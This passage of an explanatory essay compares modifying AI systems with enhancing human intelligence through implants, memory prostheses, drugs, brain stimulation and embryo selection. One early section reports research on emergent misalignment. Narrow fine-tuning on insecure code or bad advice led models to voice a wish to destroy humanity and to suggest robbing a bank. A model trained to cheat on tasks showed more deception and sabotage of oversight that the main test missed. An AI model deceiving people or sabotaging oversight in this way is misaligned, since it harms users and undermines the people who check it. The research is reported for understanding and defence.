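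| Restore | Reload the saved file | A patient can stop a drug, but nobody can undo what the brain has grown or learned |

To find out whether a change helps, a laboratory can copy a network, alter one copy, give both the same thousand questions and delete the worse one. A medical researcher has to compare groups of different people, whose natural differences hide small effects. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of $d$ standard deviations, a simple two-group trial needs about

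$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

people in each group. A gain of 3 IQ points is 0.2 SD, so the trial needs about 400 people per group, or 800 in all. Even then it yields only an average, and some of those 800 may have got worse.

### Nobody wrote the weights

Developers build a modern AI system by writing a fairly short training program, which adjusts billions of numbers called weights until the system's output improves. No one chose the individual weights, and no one can explain most of them, unlike the code in conventional software, which programmers write line by line in modules that others can check. Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft of the chapter that later made the million-fold speed argument, warned that with AI "people conclude too early that they understand it". His warning also applies to anyone who thinks a network is easy to modify because it is software.

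Retraining a network can have side effects as odd as those of any brain treatment. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which training a language model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it, and *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) describes the experiment. The training data were 6,000 ordinary programming requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the text never mentioned. The main test was eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming. After this training, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and the newer GPT-4.1 about 50%. Some of these answers were misogynistic, and others expressed a wish to destroy humanity.

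Insecure code is one of many triggers. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same result with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, a GPT-4o model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. For health advice, mild misalignment appeared when only a quarter of the training answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning also caused misalignment, even though the model received only a score for each answer.

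Those bad answers all came from AI models, so Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also tried training on chemistry answers that people had posted on a question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers caused more broad misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones caused some. In a separate experiment with risky financial advice, they varied how the learning rate rose and fell during training. No schedule noticeably improved the model's behavior elsewhere without making it worse at the narrow task.

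Researchers understand part of what goes wrong. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to separate a network's internal activity into 2.1 million distinct features, which they then searched. One feature was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Turning up this "toxic persona" feature made an ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and turning it down made the damaged models behave better. They propose that GPT-4o had picked up many characters from its original training text, and that drawing on the nasty ones was an easy way to reproduce the bad answers.

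Pushing the model away from the persona while it trains can make misalignment worse. When Drake and Eberstadt tried this on a Qwen2.5 model that was learning from bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%, and the result held up in three separate training runs. The training method also mattered. When they trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on insecure code, adjusting only a small set of added weights produced 3.4% misaligned answers, while adjusting all of the weights produced 0.3%. They studied only one family of models, and some of their results rest on a single run, so other models may behave differently.

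Surprises like these would be familiar to anyone who develops psychiatric drugs, so software's advantage must come more from how easily researchers can try a change and undo it than from how well they understand it. Drake and Eberstadt started their comparisons from identical weights and data. They ran the less compute-intensive kind of training on a single small chip, and a failed run wasted only some computing time. They also copied the persona's pattern of activity from one model into another to see whether the misbehaviour came with it. The misbehaviour appeared in 2.8% of answers, against about 1.1% for random patterns. Wang and colleagues repaired their misaligned GPT-4o with about 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, and they could always have gone back to the original file.

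Embryo selection could work even though it also relies on scores instead of understanding. But its developers would have to wait about twenty years to see how each choice turned out, while AI developers can often test a retrained model the same day.

Because software is easier to modify than a brain, it is also easier to make harmful on purpose. A few thousand bad examples are enough to produce a malicious model. Its owner can then copy it without limit, whereas a person made cruel by a brain treatment cannot be copied.

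Some changes to software are also hard to test repeatedly. Training a leading model from scratch takes months and a great deal of money, so no company does it a thousand times to compare the results. Tests also miss faults nobody thought to look for. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on programming tasks, and it scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, although other tests showed more deception and more sabotage of oversight. If a developer discovers such a fault after release, they can restore an earlier version, but this won't recall the copies other people have downloaded or reverse anything the model has already done.

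## Can neural interfaces make a healthy person more intelligent?

As of late 2026, no published trial has shown that an implant raises general reasoning in a healthy person. Implants have mostly helped paralysed people to communicate and use computers. An implant adds electronics to the brain instead of redesigning the tissue, so engineers can use metal wires and mains electricity, which evolution never had. But this may not get round the problem of improving an organ nobody fully understands.

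### From a voltage to a word

One of the best-documented implants comes from BrainGate2, a long-running American trial for people with paralysis. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, followed a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, for almost two years. When he joined, he relied on people practised at interpreting his speech. Surgeons placed four small grids, each with 64 electrodes 1.5 millimetres long, in the part of his cortex that controls the muscles of speech. His brain signals become words in six steps:

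1. Each electrode measures the voltage beside it 30,000 times a second. When a nearby neuron fires, the voltage briefly dips.
2. Software filters out slow waves and any noise common to the whole grid. It counts a spike whenever the voltage $V$ falls below $-4.5\,V_{\text{rms}}$, where $V_{\text{rms}}$ is the typical size of the signal at that electrode. It also measures the signal's power.
3. The software totals both measurements every 20 milliseconds. With 256 electrodes, this gives 512 numbers.
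4. A neural network called the decoder converts the latest numbers into a probability for each of the 39 sounds of American English, and for silence. It does so every 80 milliseconds.
5. Language models find the most likely sequence of words, using a vocabulary of 125,000.
6. The words appear on a screen, and a synthetic copy of the man's old voice can read them aloud.

The signals drift from day to day, so the software keeps retraining the decoder in the background. The man can also use the same electrodes to move a cursor. He imagines moving his right hand, and a second decoder converts the resulting brain activity into the cursor's speed and direction.

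Speech implants like the one in Neuralink's study detect attempts to move the mouth and throat, so the company's *Clinical Trials* page is generous in describing the study as decoding words from thought. The difference matters for enhancement because abstract thought is harder to label than attempted speech. Card and colleagues could train their decoder because they knew what the man was trying to say. Either they had put the sentence on his screen or he had confirmed it afterwards. Nobody can label a half-formed idea in the same way, since the person having it often can't say what it is. Researchers don't know how neurons represent abstract thought, and they have no equivalent of the prompted sentence to help them find out.

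### Why is writing cruder than reading?

An electrode writes to the brain by passing a current into the tissue, which makes neurons fire. An electrode that can pick out the spikes of a few cells will usually excite many more, including fibres that only pass through the area. The current also makes these neurons fire together, whereas neighbouring neurons normally fire at different times and for different reasons.

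Most medical brain stimulation isn't designed to imitate natural activity. *Deep brain stimulation*, a treatment for Parkinson's disease and other disorders, typically sends repetitive pulses to a target at a high or low frequency, as *Evolving Applications, Technological Challenges and Future Opportunities in Neuromodulation* (2018) explains. These pulses can stop a tremor, but they can't give a patient new knowledge.

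Mistakes are also harder to notice when a device stimulates the brain than when it decodes brain activity. Users can see and correct a word that a decoder misreads. A stimulator that sends the wrong pattern may just make the person remember something slightly less well, and researchers will discover this only after many tests.

Crude signals can still be useful if the brain has time to learn them. A cochlear implant has at most 22 or so electrodes, while the nerve it stimulates has about 30,000 fibres. Many users hear strange, mechanical sounds at first, yet after some months most can follow speech in a quiet room. But engineers knew where to send each signal because the inner ear is laid out by pitch, and nobody has a similar map for reasoning.

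### What could implants do by late 2026?

In everyday use, the man in the BrainGate2 trial averaged 56 words a minute over nearly two million words, compared with 6.8 words a minute through an interpreter. He rated 53% of his sentences as exactly right, corrected another 13%, and rated 26% as mostly right.

The trial's best-known figure, an accuracy above 99%, comes from an easier test in which he spoke prompted sentences aloud at about 31 words a minute. When he mouthed the sentences silently, which he found less tiring, he reached 50 words a minute and 96.5% accuracy. Accuracy also depends on vocabulary size. *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication* (2025), a review, gives his early results as 99.6% with a 50-word vocabulary and 97.5% with a 125,000-word vocabulary.

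Neuralink claims to have a faster speech implant. In October 2026 it announced that a participant with ALS had reached 75 words a minute in the first week of use, with 5.8% of words wrong. IT之家's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) notes that the numbers come from one person, that no peer-reviewed paper has appeared, and that the company hasn't described the task. If the participant was copying prompted sentences, the fair comparison is with the 50 words a minute reached in the silent BrainGate2 test.

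A group at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) lays its electrodes on the surface of the brain, which does less damage but blurs together the activity of many neurons. *A High-Performance Neuroprosthesis for Speech Decoding and Avatar Control* (Metzger et al., 2023) reports decoding speech at 78 words a minute for a woman paralysed by a stroke. About a quarter of the words were wrong, even though the vocabulary was only 1,024 words.

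Synchron avoids opening the skull by threading its device through a blood vessel. РБК-Україна's *Прорив від Neuralink* (2026) calls this safer, but says it mostly limits users to simple choices and clicks. Paradromics emphasises durability. Its *Preclinical Neural Signal Stability* reports two and a half years of steady recordings from a research version in sheep, and up to 26 weeks of tests with the complete device. These results don't show how fast a person could communicate using the device.

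Researchers score cursor control by having the user click on highlighted squares in a grid. With $N$ squares, $c$ correct clicks and $w$ wrong ones in $t$ seconds, the rate in bits per second is

$$B = \frac{(c-w)\,\log_2(N-1)}{t}.$$

A correct click on a 14-by-14 grid conveys 7.6 bits, so the BrainGate2 participant's rate of 2.9 bits a second is equivalent to one correct click every 2.6 seconds. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a digest of Neuralink's announcements, gives 8 to 10 bits a second as the average for an able-bodied person using a mouse. Several Neuralink users have reached that range, and one exceeded 10 bits a second in his first week.

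| System | Electrodes | Users behind the figure | Speed | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainGate2, speech | 256 in the cortex | 1 | 50 words a minute, silent test | 3.5% of words |
| Neuralink, speech | 1,024 in the cortex | 1 | 75 words a minute | 5.8% of words |
| UCSF, speech | 253 on the surface | 1 | 78 words a minute | 25% of words |
| BrainGate2, cursor | 256 in the cortex | 1 | 2.9 bits a second | Included in the rate |
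| Neuralink, cursor | 1,024 in the cortex | Several | 8 to over 10 bits a second | Included in the rate |
| Synchron, clicks | 16 in a blood vessel | A few | Simple selections | No comparable figure |

These results are remarkable for people who can't otherwise speak or use their hands. But a healthy person talks at about 150 words a minute, which is faster than any of these speech implants, and the best cursor users have only matched an ordinary person using a mouse.

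Musk expected more from Neuralink, predicting in 2024 that its users would beat the world record "by orders of magnitude" within years, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* (2024). The best Neuralink result is nearly three times the 3.7 bits a second that a Stanford study recorded in 2017. It is also close to Zheng and Meister's 10 bits a second, which fits their prediction about implants in healthy people. The test can't settle whether their prediction is right, though, because a user still has to find each square before clicking on it.

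Healthy people are unlikely to receive one of these devices soon. Neuralink's trials are for people with paralysis or severe speech impairment, and the company plans another for people with severely impaired vision. In November 2026 the company said that American regulators had approved a pivotal trial, the stage that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant remains experimental.

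### The memory prosthesis

The closest thing to an enhancement trial concerns memory. The hippocampus is a part of the brain that helps turn experiences into memories. One of its regions, CA3, sends signals to another, CA1, which passes them on. A memory prosthesis records activity in both regions, calculates the pattern CA1 produces when a memory forms, and stimulates CA1 with that pattern.

*Memory Prosthesis* (2019), a review, describes the first version, a chip for rats with three parts: one set of electrodes to record, a circuit to predict the response, and another set of electrodes to deliver it. Researchers chemically damaged the connection between CA3 and CA1, then tested whether the rats could remember one item and choose the other after a delay. Rats chose correctly more than 90% of the time with the chip and less than half the time without it, which is no better than guessing.

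Hampson and colleagues (2018) ran the first human trial. Their patients had epilepsy and already had electrodes in the hippocampus to locate the source of their seizures. Each patient saw an image and, after a delay, had to pick it out from several others. The researchers fitted a model to each patient's own neural activity and used it to stimulate CA1 while the patient looked at the image. Performance improved by about 35% across eight patients. *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks* (2026), a review, accepts this as a proof of concept but says it is not yet known whether the effect holds in larger groups or on other tasks. It adds that repetitive high-frequency stimulation of the hippocampus often makes memory worse, so the pattern and timing seem to matter.

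A later trial tested whether a fixed pattern of stimulation could help a patient remember a particular category of image. *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall of stimulus features and categories* (2024) reports that memory changed significantly in 22.4% of the combinations of patient and category, with improvements outnumbering declines by almost two to one. Nearly all the improvement came in patients whose memory was already impaired and who received stimulation on both sides of the brain.

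That last detail weakens the case for enhancement, because the benefit may depend on having a fault to correct, and a healthy hippocampus already produces a good pattern by itself. The laboratories behind these trials also describe their aim as compensating for a fault. *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients* (2022) argues that a true prosthesis must replace the output of damaged memory regions, because stimulation that relies on the surviving network may stop working as a disease progresses.

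The rat experiments are more promising, since stimulation also improved the memory of undamaged animals. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asks whether the method would work for more than a handful of memories, and whether a rat that remembers one pattern unusually well might be slower to generalise from it or to unlearn it when the world changes. He also asks whether the device would still help a subject who could use pen and paper. For example, a person who needs to remember forty pictures can photograph them.

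Even a large gain in memory wouldn't necessarily improve reasoning. Someone with an excellent memory for pictures might still be unable to follow a proof. None of these trials tested general intelligence. According to *Advances in neuroprostheses* (2026), memory prostheses remain largely exploratory because researchers don't fully understand how human memory works. Researchers know much less about how people come up with new ideas.

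### What would the computer add?

Bostrom's main objection to implants is that healthy people already have a good connection to computers without surgery, since they can read a screen and type. He puts the output of the human retina at nearly 10 million bits a second, and a large visual cortex has evolved to interpret it. A faster connection to the brain would do little for thinking unless the rest of the brain could use the extra data. Upgrading the rest of the brain would require a machine that could do most of what a brain does, which would be an AGI. If engineers could build one, there would be little reason to implant it.

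The brain might learn to use a new channel, as an infant learns to use its eyes. Adults with cochlear implants do something like this. Bostrom argues that if the brain is so good at finding patterns in unfamiliar signals, engineers could instead display the same signals on a screen or play them as sounds.

This is a strong argument against using an implant to look things up, but a weaker one against a device that changes how parts of the brain communicate. The eyes can't carry a signal from one patch of cortex to another within a few milliseconds, and they deliver information only to the early stages of vision. An implant could in principle deliver information to later stages of processing, closer to where the brain makes decisions, but an engineer would have to know what to write there.

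Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* also notes that programmers don't know how to write code that transforms signals in a way that would be useful to a brain. Suppose a mathematician is stuck on a proof and her implant contains a perfect algebra program. The implant would have to recognise her question from her neurons' activity and return the answer in a form her next thought could use. If the answer came as a sentence, she could have read it on a laptop instead, and nobody knows what a more direct form would be.

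### Linking neurons to neurons

Benson-Tilsen therefore wants to leave the computing to neurons, which can already organise themselves when connected to other neurons. Electrodes in one piece of brain tissue would record signals, and a wire or radio link would carry them to electrodes in another piece.

The most ambitious neural interface Benson-Tilsen describes would link distant areas of the same brain. About half of the human brain is white matter, the insulated fibres that carry signals over long distances, compared with about a tenth in rodents. These fibres take up space and energy, so this many would be unlikely to evolve unless communication between areas was valuable. Benson-Tilsen infers that more communication might make a person cleverer. He estimates that a major effect on problem-solving would take more than a million connections, while current implants provide fewer than ten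 thousand.

Split-brain surgery gives some reason to doubt that adding connections would make people more intelligent. Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of about 200 million fibres that joins the brain's two halves. The patients' scores on ordinary intelligence tests usually change little. If losing 200 million long-range connections changes scores so little, adding one million might not help much. The comparison is loose, because the operation leaves the wiring within each half intact and standard tests may miss subtler losses. Still, it's evidence from human patients, whereas the case for adding connections rests on a comparison between species.

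Electrodes would also be poor substitutes for synapses. Real synapses often carry signals back from the receiving cell as well as forward, and this feedback may be important for learning. A wire from one electrode to another would not carry it.

The other version connects two people. Benson-Tilsen thinks this might need only about a hundredth as many connections, so devices not much larger than today's could support it. The two people might exchange impressions that are hard to put into words, and do it faster than by talking. He thinks this makes the idea worth trying, but he isn't sure it would make anyone much better at philosophy.

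Researchers have sent useful signals between the brains of rats. In *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus* (2013), they recorded activity in CA1 while donor rats performed a memory task, then stimulated CA1 in other rats with the donors' patterns. The recipients did better after delays that were new to them. But the rats only had to remember a simple choice, and two brains could share a signal for that without sharing a code for anything as complicated as a theory. The result is therefore compatible with Bostrom's argument that each brain develops its own way of representing complex ideas.

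Human experiments have been much simpler. In *BrainNet* (2019), Rajesh Rao's group at the University of Washington connected three people playing a game like Tetris. Two of them could see the whole screen, and electrodes on their scalps detected whether they wanted to rotate the falling block. A magnetic coil then sent each answer to the third player, who saw a flash of light for "yes" and no flash for "no". The groups got the answer right about 81% of the time. Each message carried one bit, and the players could have done better by speaking.

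The *Overview* also proposes connecting a person's brain to neurons grown in a dish. The size of the skull would not limit how many neurons a laboratory could add. But researchers would first have to grow tissue that does something useful for thinking, and Benson-Tilsen isn't confident that this is possible.

### How long until a million connections?

Going from ten thousand connections to a million is a hundredfold increase, which takes $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ doublings. *How Advances in Neural Recording Affect Data Analysis* (Stevenson and Kording, 2011) found that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that rate, the increase would take about 46 years, until the early 2070s.

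That calculation starts from a generous figure. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, so reaching a million would take almost ten doublings. BrainGate's first participant received 96 electrodes in 2004 and Neuralink's first received 1,024 in 2024, which suggests a rough pace of one doubling every 5.9 years.

| Doubling time | Years to a million, starting from 10,000 | Years to a million, starting from 1,024 |
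|---|---|---|
| 7 years (Stevenson and Kording) | 46 | 70 |
| 5.9 years (human implants, 2004 to 2024) | 39 | 58 |
| 2 years (a pace like that of computer chips) | 13 | 20 |

A new technique could break the trend. By 2021 a microscope had recorded about a million neurons at once in a mouse, about twice a second. But the method requires a window in the skull and neurons that make a fluorescent protein, so surgeons can't simply use it in people.

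The dates in the table look optimistic for two other reasons. Stevenson and Kording counted neurons that scientists could record, but a link between brain areas also has to write signals to neurons. The requirement of a million is Benson-Tilsen's guess, and if the true number is a hundred million, reaching it would take another 6.6 doublings, or 46 more years at the historical rate.

### Damage, failure and the odds for a volunteer

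More connections also mean more injury. Benson-Tilsen uses the term "butcher number" for the number of neurons an electrode kills for each one it records, and he says it is currently above one. If it were ten, a million connections would kill ten million neurons. That is only about 0.01% of the brain's 86 billion, but the losses would be concentrated in the areas the device was supposed to improve.

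Bleeding might be a bigger problem. Neuralink's implant has 64 flexible threads with 16 electrodes each, and a robot inserts each thread with a needle while trying to avoid blood vessels. A million electrodes of this design would need 62,500 threads, and each insertion could cause bleeding.

Implants can also stop working properly after a successful operation. In the weeks after Neuralink's first human surgery, some of the implant's threads came out of the patient's brain. The company disclosed this only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it, according to Popular Science's *Neuralink admits patient’s brain implant is partially ‘retracted’* (2024). Musk later said that 10 to 15% of that patient's implant was working. Engineers changed the software, and the patient ended up controlling the cursor better than before. In the second patient, 39% of the electrodes worked. Neuralink has since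 changed its methods and reports better signals in 18 of its next 20 participants.

Other devices have lasted longer. In the BrainGate2 participant, more than 90% of the electrodes on each grid could still detect spikes after 19 months. *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces* (2026) describes a person with late-stage ALS who used a simpler implant at home for about seven years. A healthy thirty-year-old would want an implant to last fifty years, or would have to accept repeated brain surgery.

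The safety record is encouraging but small. *Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study of the BrainGate Neural Interface System* (Rubin et al., 2023) covers 14 people and more than 12,000 days of use. It reports 68 harmful events related to the device, six of them serious, but no infections inside the skull and no deaths or lasting disability caused by the device. Neuralink said in January 2026 that none of its 21 participants had suffered a serious device-related event, but the true risk could still be quite high. If each person's chance of such an event is $p$, the chance that all 21 avoid it is $(1-p)^{21}$, which stays above 5% until $p$ reaches about 13%.

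Deep brain stimulation has a much longer record. The operation causes symptomatic bleeding in the brain in roughly 1–2% of patients, and infections are somewhat more common. It can also affect thinking. Bostrom cites a study in which Parkinson's patients with implants did worse than a comparison group on verbal fluency, attention and verbal memory.

A 1% chance of a disabling bleed may be acceptable to a man who can otherwise communicate only seven words a minute. Giving implants to a thousand gifted researchers at the same risk would probably disable about ten of them. The others would depend on the manufacturer for repairs and software. More than 350 blind people received retinal implants from the American company Second Sight, which stopped supporting the device when it ran short of money, leaving some of them with obsolete implants in their eyes.

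## How much could drugs, genes and added neurons raise intelligence?

No drug, stimulation device or training programme has yet come close to strongly enhancing a healthy adult's intelligence. The measured gains are small and mostly in attention or memory. Genetic methods have a stronger basis, because people's genes already produce large differences in intelligence, but these methods mostly work before birth.

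### Pills, currents and practice

Researchers usually report these gains as a standardised mean difference, which is the gap between the average scores of the treated and untreated groups divided by the standard deviation. A difference of 0.2 would equal 3 points on an IQ test, although few of the studies used IQ tests.

*How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) pooled 47 studies of people who were not short of sleep. Modafinil, a drug for narcolepsy, improved performance by 0.12 standard deviations. Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, improved it by 0.21, with its largest effects on recall (0.43) and sustained attention (0.42). Dextroamphetamine had no detectable effect. The studies measured performance in the hours after a dose, so they provide little evidence of how regular use affects a person's work.

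Stimulants may also be least useful where strong enhancement would matter most. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, gave 40 volunteers all three drugs and a placebo, in sessions at least a week apart. The volunteers had to fill a knapsack with the most valuable set of items under a weight limit, a puzzle with no quick method that always works. On the drugs they generally worked longer and moved more items, but each move gained them less. Their chance of finding the best answer did not change significantly, and the average value of their knapsacks fell slightly. People who made above-average moves on the placebo tended to make below-average moves on the drugs. The trial was small and tested only single doses, but it gives some reason to doubt that pills would make a gifted mathematician better.

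Transcranial alternating current stimulation passes a weak current through the scalp to strengthen natural brain rhythms. In *A meta-analysis showing improved cognitive performance in healthy young adults*, Lee, Lee and Kang (2023) combined 56 studies with 1,797 participants and found a gain of 0.16 in performance, with no reliable change in reaction time. They also found signs of publication bias, which arises when studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

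That bias can account for most of an apparent effect. In *Effect of theta-transcranial alternating current stimulation on working memory performance*, Hou, Mao and Zhang (2025) found a gain of 0.405 across 21 studies. When they added estimated results for missing studies, the gain fell to 0.082, with a margin of error that included zero. They still concluded that the stimulation works, which is hard to reconcile with their correction. But the correction is a guess about unseen studies, so a small benefit remains possible.

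Some laboratories combine brain stimulation with cognitive training. Jaeggi (2024), in *MAXIMIZING COGNITIVE TRAINING OUTCOMES WITH SIMULTANEOUS BRAIN STIMULATION*, reports faster learning across four studies of 257 younger and older adults who received a weak direct current while they trained. The effects on working memory were mixed, and people who started with lower scores typically gained more.

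Practice makes people better at what they practise. The dispute is whether they also improve on tasks only loosely related to the training, which is called far transfer. Someone who practises remembering the letter shown two steps earlier and then does well at three steps has shown near transfer. A higher IQ score would be far transfer. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, review a combined analysis of 332 samples that covers memory exercises, video games, music and chess. They report near transfer. The average effect size for far transfer was 0.12 at first, and fell to 0.00 once they corrected for publication bias and kept only studies whose control group also did some engaging activity.

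| Method | Average gain before correction | What happened under scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Modafinil, single dose | 0.12 SD | Gains confined to some abilities |
| Methylphenidate, single dose | 0.21 SD | Strongest for recall and attention |
| Theta-rhythm stimulation | 0.41 SD on working memory | 0.08 SD after correcting for publication bias |
| Cognitive training, far transfer | 0.12 SD | 0.00 SD with active controls and the same correction |

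*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Cognitive Interventions* gives a higher average of 0.29, but it combines healthy adults with people who have mild cognitive impairment, so part of the gain may be recovery.

Schooling has a better record than any of these methods. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) estimated that each extra year adds 1 to 5 IQ points. Psychologists disagree about how much of this gain is general ability and how much is skill at the kinds of problems found on tests. But the most gifted researchers have usually had about as much education as they can use.

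### The arithmetic of choosing an embryo

In IVF, a clinic fertilises several eggs and can take a few cells from each embryo for DNA testing. A laboratory calculates a polygenic score for each embryo, and the parents choose the one with the highest. The expected gain over picking at random is

$$G = i_n \times r_w \times \sigma_w.$$

The selection intensity, $i_n$, is how many standard deviations the best of $n$ embryos stands above the average one. It is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. $r_w$ is the correlation between the score and actual IQ within families, and $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation of IQ among siblings. Siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, so $\sigma_w$ is $15 \times \sqrt{0.5}$, or 10.6 points.

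Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* cites a score that explains a little over 12% of the variation in IQ. The square root of 0.12 gives a correlation of 0.35, so for ten embryos

$$G = 1.54 \times 0.35 \times 10.6 \approx 5.7 \text{ IQ points}.$$

This estimate is probably too high, because a score usually predicts differences between unrelated people better than differences between siblings. Parents who pass on favourable variants also tend to provide a more favourable home, which siblings share. If the correlation drops by a quarter inside families, the gain is about 4.2 points. Many embryos also fail to become babies. If each has a 50% chance of becoming one, the parents end up with the best of about five instead of ten, and the expected gain falls to roughly 3 points.

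The result for any one child is also very uncertain. Even with the full 0.35 correlation, about three in ten of the chosen children would have a lower IQ than their parents' embryos would have produced on average.

Published estimates of the gain from embryo selection differ less than they appear to, because most of the disagreement comes from the assumed quality of the genetic score. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) estimated what selection could achieve once geneticists had identified the relevant variants. They used a standard deviation of 7.5 points for the part of IQ that selection could affect, which gives a gain of 11.5 points for the best of ten embryos. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, the independent researcher Gwern Branwen assumed that common variants explain 33% of the variation in intelligence and calculated an upper bound of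 9 points.

Karavani and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, estimated that parents could raise a child's IQ by about 2.5 points by selecting embryos with the polygenic scores then available. They also tested the method on height, which scores predict much more accurately, in 28 families with an average of ten grown children. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families.

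| Estimate | Embryos | Share of IQ variation explained | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom | 10 | 50%, implied | 11.5 points |
| *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* | 10 | 33% | 9 points |
| Karavani and colleagues | 5 | About 5% | 2.5 points |
| Score cited in the *Overview* | 10 | 12% | 5.7 points, before the deductions above |

Companies already sell the service. The Guardian reported in 2024 that Heliospect, an American start-up, was telling customers that choosing the best of ten embryos would add more than six IQ points. By the formula, that requires a within-family correlation of at least 0.37. The company, now called Herasight, reports a correlation of about 0.4 after allowing for the unreliability of the short intelligence tests in its data. Its own researchers tested the score, though they used siblings, which is the right comparison. In June 2025 a competitor,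 Nucleus Genomics, began offering embryo analysis that includes IQ.

No one has yet checked either company's claim on children born from selected embryos, and no one will be able to for years. The scores are also less accurate for people of non-European ancestry, because the data came mostly from European volunteers. The claimed gain of six points is plausible for a couple of European ancestry with ten good embryos, but it is far below the 30 points that count as strong enhancement.

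### Why repeated selection and editing could go further

Screening more embryos has diminishing returns. Going from 10 to 1,000 takes a hundred times as much laboratory work but only roughly doubles the gain, because $i_n$ rises from 1.54 to 3.24. Selection is also limited to the variants the parents carry.

Iterated embryo selection gets past this by breeding in the laboratory. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the method credits Carl Shulman with describing its current form in 2009. Technicians would select the best embryos, derive stem cells from them, turn those cells into sperm and eggs, and combine these to make new embryos. Several generations could pass in a few years without anyone being born. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that five rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos would add at most about 65 IQ points, assuming near-perfect knowledge of the genetics. A score with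 a correlation of 0.35 is half as accurate as the one they assumed, and would give about half the gain.

Nobody can yet make the sperm and eggs. In 2025 a group at Oregon Health & Science University put the nuclei of human skin cells into donated eggs and induced them to discard half their chromosomes. Of 82 eggs, about 9% grew into early embryos after fertilisation, and all of these had abnormal chromosomes. This is progress on a problem whose solution looked remote in 2009, but it is still far from a method that has to succeed five times in a row.

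Editing changes the variants directly, without breeding. Branwen's analysis of *embryo editing* uses one of the largest effects known in 2015, which was worth about half an IQ point. One edit of that size would make little difference, but a hundred would in principle add 50 points. In practice, gaining 50 points would take more than a hundred edits, since most variants have smaller effects and the first estimates of the largest ones tend to be too high.

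Editing also requires more precise knowledge than selection of which variants affect intelligence. Neighbouring stretches of DNA are usually inherited together, so a variant can predict intelligence just because it sits beside the one that matters. This is harmless when choosing between embryos, because the chosen embryo inherits the whole stretch. But editing only the neighbouring variant would have no effect on intelligence. If geneticists were only 50% sure of each target, about half of the edits would add risk without any benefit.

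The edits themselves can go wrong. Standard CRISPR cuts both strands of the DNA and relies on the cell to repair the break. *Allele-Specific Chromosome Removal after Cas9 Cleavage in Human Embryos* (Zuccaro et al., 2020) found that about half of the breaks stayed unrepaired, and the embryos often lost part or all of a chromosome. Newer base and prime editors avoid cutting both strands and make fewer errors of this kind, but even a small error rate adds up over hundreds of changes. An edit may also change only some of an embryo's cells, so the few cells removed for testing may not match the rest.

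Benson-Tilsen thinks the main bottleneck is the cell's epigenetic state. Sperm and eggs carry chemical marks that help determine which genes switch on, and some genes work properly only if the mother's and father's copies carry different marks. Cells that have spent months in a dish can lose this pattern. Cloning shows how much these marks matter, since Dolly the sheep was the only live birth from 277 reconstructed eggs. Benson-Tilsen suggests using chromosomes from natural sperm, eggs or newly fertilised embryos, whose marks are already right.

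Most variants also affect more than one trait. In a genetic study of nearly 270,000 people, Savage, Jansen and colleagues (2018) found that variants associated with higher intelligence tend to go with longer life and less ADHD, Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia, but more autism. Most of these associations are favorable, and a laboratory could include the risk of autism in its score. But it can only control for side effects that researchers have measured in many people, and there are no comparable data on, say, how kind people are when they have power over others.

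### Would ten standard deviations of score add 50 IQ points?

Benson-Tilsen's case for germline engineering depends on a short calculation. If a laboratory could raise an embryo's polygenic score by 10 SD, and the score has a correlation with IQ of at least one third, the expected gain is

$$10 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times 15 = 50 \text{ IQ points}.$$

He thinks one method could achieve this in a few months at a cost of very roughly $100,000 per genome, if researchers first learn to make cultured cells go through meiosis, the division that produces sperm and eggs. The calculation depends on the assumptions that the whole correlation reflects what the genes do, that the modified cell develops normally, and that the benefits keep adding up at scores no human has ever had.

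The first is fairly easy to correct. If a quarter of the correlation comes from the family home, the gain is about 37 points, which would still be strong enhancement.

Existing genetic variation is large enough to allow a change of this size. If 1,000 variants had equal effects, and the helpful version of each made up half of all copies in the population, the average person would carry 1,000 helpful copies out of a possible 2,000, since everyone has two copies of each. One standard deviation would be about 22 copies, so someone 10 standard deviations above average would carry about 1,224. Each of those variants would be common in healthy people, though the combination would be new.

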